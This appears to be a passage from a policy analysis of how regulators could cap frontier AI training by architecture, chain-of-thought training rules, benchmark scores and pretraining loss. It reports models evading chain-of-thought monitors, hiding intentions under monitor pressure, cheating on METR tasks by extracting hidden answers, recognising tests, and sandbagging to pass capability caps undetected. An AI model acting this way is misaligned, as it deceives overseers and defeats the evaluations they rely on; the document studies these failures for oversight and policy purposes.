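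An assessor can work out this depth before training from the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model. Ordinary RL does not change it, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. The number is therefore stable enough for a rule, but a model could stay under the limit and still be hard to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues add that a low-depth model might inherit some dangers from a high-depth teacher, so developers should disclose when they distil from one.

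Developers have a commercial reason to use these designs. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model used recurrent depth, running text through the same layers more than once. This method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but it leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. After the news alarmed safety researchers, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By that account, Astra would have complied with a limit set at ten times today's depth.

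Astra was nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade chain-of-thought monitors when testers told them to try, though it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and joint lead author of the 2025 paper, attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to the architecture.

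Later evidence suggests that pretraining plays a large role in how well models reason without writing. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that both lower perplexity and some architectural changes make models better at it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence that lowering perplexity consistently has this effect. A ban on latent reasoning would stop developers from adding a lot of unwritten reasoning at once, but ordinary progress in pretraining would still add some.

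A ban could also cover designs that do little harm. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that can do some of its reasoning in latent space and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought, but warns that a large amount of RL might change this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, rather than face a ban, developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning, other things being equal, at least until researchers can get similar insight by studying a model's internal workings. A developer that follows this advice can often reach the same capability with longer written reasoning, but each use of the model then takes more computation.

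### Training on the chain of thought

Even with an ordinary architecture, a developer can make the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring by rewarding or penalising what the model writes there. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested this by adding a monitor's verdict to the reward in RL. A little of this pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under too much pressure, the agents continued to cheat at a significant rate but hid their intentions. Because this is hard to detect, the paper suggests that developers may have to give up the benefit and not apply such pressure to the chain of thought, a sacrifice it calls a "monitorability tax".

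OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. Anthropic says it does not train against chain-of-thought monitoring, apart from filtering some fine-tuning examples taken from earlier models. Both companies have accidentally broken these rules.

Anthropic disclosed that an error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models, but says it may have affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. On one test of carrying out a secret side task, the success rate in cases with long chains of thought rose from about zero in earlier models to 3.8%. Nobody can say whether the error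 contributed to this rise, because there is no correctly trained copy of the model for comparison. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that a smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's lapse affected more models. Its disclosure, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two "mini" models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. These incidents show that a small amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading need not be disastrous, and that a company can sincerely adopt a rule against it and still break that rule for months.

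Forbidding reward code from reading the chain of thought may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to produce safe-looking answers may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so RL reinforces both. A rule would also have to address length penalties. If a developer deducts points for every token the model writes, to save money, training pushes the model to write less reasoning even though the reward code never reads it.

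A complete ban on training the chain of thought would forbid some training that makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer, without using a monitor's verdict. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better ways of making models safe. A ban on penalising suspicious thoughts, with an exemption for methods that outsiders have tested, would fit the evidence better than a complete ban.

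### How quickly such rules age

Evidence about training methods can become outdated within months. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on a study of whether models could follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a particular word. More RL reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten. By November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that RL can increase this ability. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a success rate of 61% for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A regulator who encouraged RL in the spring because it made models easier to monitor would have had to reconsider by the autumn. The measure is also indirect, since Inc. Russia reports that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors.

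Rules on training methods also concern what developers most want to keep secret. Anthropic's risk report redacts parts of its account of training to protect intellectual property, even though the company published the report to reassure the public. Publishing a ban on an obscure technique can suggest to competitors that the technique works.

Supporters of method rules can reply that a few narrow bans would be easier to state than a limit on what a model can do. An engineer can follow a short rule such as "Reward code must not read the chain of thought" before the run begins. By contrast, OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI does not define that limit. Sheffield and colleagues similarly favour depth as a measure because an assessor can calculate it with fewer judgement calls, whereas nobody has settled which tasks or how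 much elicitation a direct measure of monitorability should use. This reply is persuasive for rules that protect monitoring, but much weaker for a cap on parameters or the RL share, because the developer can reach the forbidden capability by a permitted route.

### What a verifier could check

The finished model reveals little about most of these settings, so the verifier usually needs the developer's code or logs:

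| Rule | Code and plans before the run | Logs of the run | Finished model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of RL | Planned share only | Yes, once the rule defines RL and the unit | No |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the weights |
| Number of training tokens | Planned number only | Yes | No |
| Length of RL tasks | Time or token limits | Yes | No |
| Unwritten reasoning | Yes, from the architecture | Yes | Partly, by testing the model without a chain of thought |
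| Reward code that reads the chain of thought | Yes, unless there is an error | Yes | Only indirect signs |

Logs are especially useful for the last rule, because both companies' lapses were mistakes that an inspector could not have found by reading their plans. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found its lapses by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs. A verifier could require every developer to run such a scan and use transcript checks to confirm that the logs were genuine.

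Tests on the finished model can show that its chain of thought has become less useful but not why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another language model score whether the text is legible and covers the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses for its own tests. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding information in its choice of words. An outsider needs the full chain of thought for most of these tests, but the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing it because public scrutiny might lead developers to clean it up.

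A verifier may be able to check rules on architecture without seeing the design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that a company publish the approximate depth of its most capable models, including internal prototypes, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights. Outside evaluators would interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Redwood Research accepts that this would disclose some intellectual property, though a single multiple reveals far less than the design.

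## Benchmark performance as a limit

A rule on benchmark performance would limit only what the trained model can do, leaving developers free to choose their compute, data and methods. Performance is closer to the danger than any other quantity a rule could use. The rule might forbid training a model that scores above 60% on a named test of hacking skill. A developer could not get around it with a more efficient algorithm, because a model that is better at hacking should score higher however it was trained.

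Benchmark performance is also the last property to become known. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on ways to slow AI down, Rodriguez (2026) likes the logic of halting development at set levels of dangerous capability, but objects that such a limit usually takes effect when a model is already close to dangerous. By then hackers could steal the model, and if it is capable enough, it might try to escape.

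### Testing during the run

One remedy is to test the checkpoints that developers already save during training and stop the run when a score gets near the limit. But good tests are slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and the rule requires a two-week evaluation after every ten days of training. Pausing for each of the nine evaluations before the end would stretch the run to 226 days. If training continues during the evaluations, each result is for a version of the model that is two weeks out of date.

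Developers can save time by running quick automated tests often and reserving slow ones for models that look close to a limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a similar practice at some companies, which watch "leading indicators", such as benchmark scores and perplexity on scientific text, throughout training and investigate any unexpected jump. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of a dangerous skill, with experts reviewing the results, take a few days to a couple of weeks.

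Early checkpoints are hard to test, even when the tester has plenty of time. A model halfway through pretraining follows instructions badly, so a low score may be weak evidence of what it could do after fine-tuning. The tester would have to post-train a copy first, preferably with the methods the developer plans to use. Checkpoints from the RL stage are easier to test because the model can already attempt whole tasks.

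Companies sometimes pause a training run because of a capability they find in the model. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest run for a few weeks in 2026, after discovering that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause was voluntary and expensive, and it came after the model had acquired the skill.

### Forecasting a score

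A developer could instead predict the score before the run by training a series of smaller models and extrapolating. This works well for pretraining loss, but Shavit (2023) did not consider it reliable for skills. One difficulty is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so every small model may score close to zero on a hard test, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

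Forecasts can miss even when they draw on a long record. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of how hard a task models could do without writing out any reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. Their forecast was for the trend across the whole field. A developer extrapolating from its own small models would know more about the planned run, but it would have the same problem if a change of method broke the trend.

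A forecast is therefore more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding whether a run is legal. A regulator could require frequent tests for any run with a substantial chance of approaching the limit. It could also set the stopping point below the level it fears, and this margin has to be wider when the forecast is less reliable.

### What a score depends on

A model's benchmark score can change substantially with its tools, its prompts, the amount of time and text it is allowed, or the rules for marking its answers. The examples below come from an Epoch AI study reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and METR (2026), which evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

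| What changed | Test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and sampling settings | GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 74% to 80% for the same model |
| Scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Up to 11 percentage points |
| Counting refusals as successes | Practical laboratory knowledge | 63% to 90% for Astra |
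| Counting cheating as success | METR's software tasks | 11 hours to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |

If a law set a cap of 77% on GPQA Diamond without specifying the software, the model in the first row could be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The last two rows, which concern only marking, show the largest changes. Refusals have also become a common problem for outside testers. When safety filters flagged a question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, testers could either count it as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model answered roughly 8% of tasks in tests by the company Artificial Analysis.

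A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, because too tight a limit would make it look weaker than it is. The machine-learning problems on which Epoch AI found no acceleration give models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent RL has not focused on conditions like these.

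Researchers can express such gains as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues did this in 2023 for techniques applied after initial training, including tools, better prompts and picking the best of several answers. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, though fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Newer estimates tend to combine these gains with improvements in pretraining. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software of all kinds cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

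A model that scores below a cap can exceed it a year later with better tools. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or different scaffolding could bring out behaviour its testers never saw. A regulator could require one standard test set-up, which would make scores repeatable but miss what a more skilled user might achieve. It could instead ask testers to get the best performance they can, which would come closer to measuring the real danger but make the result depend on the testers' skill. A sensible rule would probably use the standard set-up for the official score and set the cap low enough to allow for later improvements.

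Auditing the tests does not remove the problem. Auditors often reword a benchmark's questions, or make other small changes to them, to check whether the scores still measure what they should. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) identified five ways hidden details of an audit's software can produce its conclusions, and demonstrated each one on safety benchmarks.

### Saturation

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was hard for models when it came out in 2020. Lee traces the best results from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the answer key can hardly score above 93%. A cap of 95% on MMLU would never have stopped a training run, and a cap of 92% would not have distinguished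 a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

Newer tests can also contain errors. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in this leading mathematics benchmark and found that models' scores rose, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. Such a change matters little for comparing models, but under a cap on scores it would have made some legal models illegal.

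### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare candidates who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues, who developed this version of it, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. The researchers used software to fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

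The next table applies the formula to three of the paper's estimated capabilities and two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4:

| Model | Capability | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 1.0) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 92% | 3% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | over 99% | 65% |

o1 and GPT-5 get similar scores on the easy benchmark but clearly different scores on the hard one. The calculation can also be reversed to get a model's capability from its score. If a new model scored 80% on the hard benchmark, its capability would be 2.5 + ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 4, or about 2.85.

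The example also shows that near the middle of the curve, a small error in forecasting capability becomes a large error in forecasting the benchmark score. A developer who expected a capability of 2.5 and got 2.7 would have forecast 50% on the hard benchmark but would see 69%. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in this study, so the difference of 0.2 is between four and five months of progress.

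For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The new model in the example would score about 155. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results.

A legal limit based on the index would be hard to apply in close cases. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval of about 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scores 152, with an interval of 149 to 157. A cap of 153 would have forbidden Gemini 3 Pro and allowed GPT-5.2, although the scores were too uncertain to distinguish the two models reliably. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is almost seven points wide, which equals about half a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

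The scores also shift as new results come in, so a model could become illegal because another developer's model was tested, even if its own results had not changed. A law could freeze the formula and the list of benchmarks on a given date, but the index would then saturate, as single benchmarks do.

A single score can also hide differences between a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on programming and worse on a test with images than their overall capability predicted, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. A model built for hacking might therefore score well below a general cap. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index would suit a rule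 about hacking much better.

Everyone bound by the cap would also have to use the same version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the group, Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so the company's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The index is better suited to tracking the pace of the whole field. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. A regulator could respond to such a speedup by tightening some other limit, without deciding whether a particular model scored half a point too high.

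### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is more concrete than an index score. METR gives an AI agent six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has also paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

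A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

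The horizon has grown very quickly. METR reported GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, and by February 2026 it estimated well over ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR currently estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. When the Epoch index was launched, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly five points on the index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The two measures therefore rank models in broadly the same order, though they share some weaknesses.

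METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models reliably. In May 2026 the group added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The hardest tasks take a person only about 30 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

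Longer tasks would help, and their cost is modest for the industry. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Finding experienced people willing to spend a month on one task is harder.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difficulty a regulator would face. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

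Even the narrowest of those intervals spans a factor of eight, or three doublings, which is more than a year of progress at 129 days per doubling. Regulators could not enforce a limit of one doubling of the horizon per year with a measurement this uncertain.

Other choices have smaller effects, but together they still matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the estimates for leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, lowering its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, most of the 14 estimates it recalculated stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the trend, although those intervals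 were wide.

METR still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Such expert judgement can be used to decide whether a model needs more scrutiny, but it is a weaker basis for a cap, because a developer whose expensive model just exceeded the cap would dispute the assumptions behind it.

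### Scores that are too low

Developers now want high benchmark scores, which attract customers. Epoch AI compared the results that companies reported on GPQA Diamond with its own. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported 86.4% and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A cap on scores would give developers near the limit a reason to score low. They could do so by using a clumsy scaffold, allowing too little time to reason, or training the model to refuse certain questions, and they could present each of these as an ordinary design choice.

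A model may also affect its own result, because recent models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, evaluated Astra shortly before its release. At the second-highest reasoning setting it reported, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 51%. In OpenAI's simulation of its ordinary internal programming work, which was designed to look real, Astra's rate was about 10%, up from 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only what the models wrote, so the models may have recognised tests more often.

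A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, would be a worse problem for a performance cap. Rodriguez says researchers have caught models sandbagging when the models worked out that a high score would prevent their release, as it would under a cap.

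To test how well it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to lower their scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both dropped from about 85% to 69%, low enough to pass under a cap of 75%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, software that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

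METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was so visible. If OpenAI could detect frequent cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also have noticed something worse. But METR says a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

Fine-tuning offers a partial defence. Examiners who train a copy of the model on the tested task, as in Shavit's interactive benchmarks, may bring out an ability that prompting alone does not. This takes more time and needs far deeper access than prompting. Examiners also have to decide when to stop, since with enough training data they would be teaching the model a new skill instead of uncovering one it had.

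### Scores that are too high

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability if the test questions and answers get into its training data, because the model can remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make these models look closer to the leading models than they are. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking that test material has not entered the training data.

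Private tests are the usual protection against leaks. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and METR will test an open model only through a hosting company that keeps no copy of the exchange. Removing the public tasks barely changes the 50% horizon for most models but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on a public set of research tasks. Those scores seem legitimate, so a gap between public and private results does not prove that anything leaked.

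Cheating also raises scores. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic marking had counted as successes. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review each flagged run before METR finalises a score.

If a model scored above a cap, its developer would have a strong incentive to blame leaked test questions. A verifier could settle the dispute only with a test the developer had never seen.

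### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks based on what a model can do. Each names abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, the framework requires stronger protection or a further assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

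Companies usually begin with tests that take few resources and move on to better ones only where necessary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers use a FLOP threshold to exclude small models, unless they are specialised in something like biological sequences. If benchmarks show that a model is weaker than one already judged safe, the assessment can stop there. If not, the company tests particular skills that experts regard as obstacles to a real attack. The most direct test simulates much of the attack, for instance by comparing how far novices get with and without the model, but this takes so many resources that companies may not be able to repeat it for every model.

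OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how test scores feed into such a decision. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and for the High level in biology it ran four tests of practical laboratory skill and compared the results with those of human experts. Astra scored 56% on virology problems, where the threshold was 31%, and 41% on correcting errors in laboratory protocols, where it was 54%. On practical laboratory knowledge, Astra passed the 80% threshold only after OpenAI counted refusals as successes. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treated the model as High.

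Astra also became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model's checkpoints, tightening isolation, monitoring all the model's work with tools, and stopping any work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It then released the model, which a cap at the same level would have forbidden.

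These frameworks also let each company set its own thresholds and evaluate its own models. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A public rule would need an independent body to set the thresholds and decide which companies had crossed them.

### What an outside evaluator needs

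Outside evaluators need access to a model before its release. Independent testers who rely on public access could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic did not release it to the public. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, but even that is too late for a limit on training, which would require access to checkpoints during the run.

Which version of a model evaluators test matters as much as when they test it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual guard rails, and a version that showed its full chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to its own agent software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. These are good conditions for testing what a model will do when asked. The published list of what METR received does not include the right to fine-tune the model, which an evaluator would want if it suspected hidden abilities.

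Time is often the scarcest resource. METR's evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, but had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how well Astra could reason without writing but could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent.

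Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's experts also found a way round all of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI did not have time to verify the final configuration properly before release. OpenAI was not obliged to wait for AISI or to follow its advice.

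An evaluator also has to be free to publish an unwelcome result. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a performance cap depended on such tests, the law would have to guarantee evaluators' access and their right to report the score.

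## Pretraining loss as a limit

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. A verifier could measure loss in minutes or hours instead of weeks, and the developer can track it throughout pretraining. Loss was also still falling in 2026, when many older benchmarks had saturated. Because a lower loss means a better model, the rule would set a minimum loss. If the minimum were 0.80, a developer would have to stop pretraining before the loss fell below 0.80.

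### From probabilities to a single number

For a held-out text of T tokens, the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. Perplexity is e^L, so the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's publications equals the loss.

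Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 0.83, for a perplexity of 2.3. The token with a probability of 0.1 accounts for more than two thirds of the total loss.

Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program can use the model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A loss of 0.80 nats per token equals 1.15 bits per token. If a token covers four bytes (32 bits) of ordinary text, the compressed file is about 28 times smaller. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor.

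### Why developers' figures do not match

Each developer splits text with its own software, called a tokeniser. A tokeniser that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one covers more text and is harder. The loss per token rises even if the model understands the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

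The table shows two models that compress the same 44-megabyte text equally well:

| | Shorter tokens | Longer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Tokens in the text | 11 million | 10 million |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.88 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 2.41 |
| Loss over the whole text | 8.8 million nats | 8.8 million nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

A cap of 0.85 nats per token would forbid the first model and allow the second. The difference of 0.08 is as large as the gap OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

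Loss measured in bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI employee who calls the internal codebase the company's best held-out text, because staff know it has not leaked onto the internet. Another jokes that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

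Code follows strict rules and is repetitive, so models can predict much of it easily. The scaling formula in the section on compute caps gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, but that figure is for different text and a different tokeniser from GPT-4's 0.91. Comparing the two would not show how much better GPT-4 is.

The choice of test text can change which of two models has the lower loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 on code and 1.90 on medical papers, and another has 0.86 and 1.78. A rule against going below 0.83 on code would stop only the first model, while a rule against going below 1.84 on medical papers would stop only the second. If legislators were mainly worried about biological weapons, company code would be a poor choice of test text. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which saw so little code in training that their loss on code is a poor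 guide to their general ability.

A regulator may be able to convert a loss limit from one text to another. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that the losses of models trained on different datasets follow regular curves when plotted against each other, even when one dataset is all code and another has none. To use such a curve, the regulator would first need measurements of several models of different sizes on both texts. The two companies that have published their figures have not done this. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that readers can compare only the shapes of the companies' curves, because each company uses its own data and units.

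### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki set out the case for loss on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, along with the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argues that new abilities mostly arise from better pretraining and that researchers then find ways to use them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
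| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chains of thought |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When staff switched to the model at 0.76, it began producing one important result after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research as soon as 2027, with AI finding a run of major improvements to pretraining. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of that fall to long-term research and investment in computing, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

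Pachocki proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 window before anyone uses one. He also proposes that they set a first common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that now read a model's chain of thought. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

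A limit on loss suits this milestone because lower loss is linked to the weakening of the safeguard that Pachocki wants to replace. As the evidence on training methods showed, models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki also expects models in the new window to recognise tests more often.

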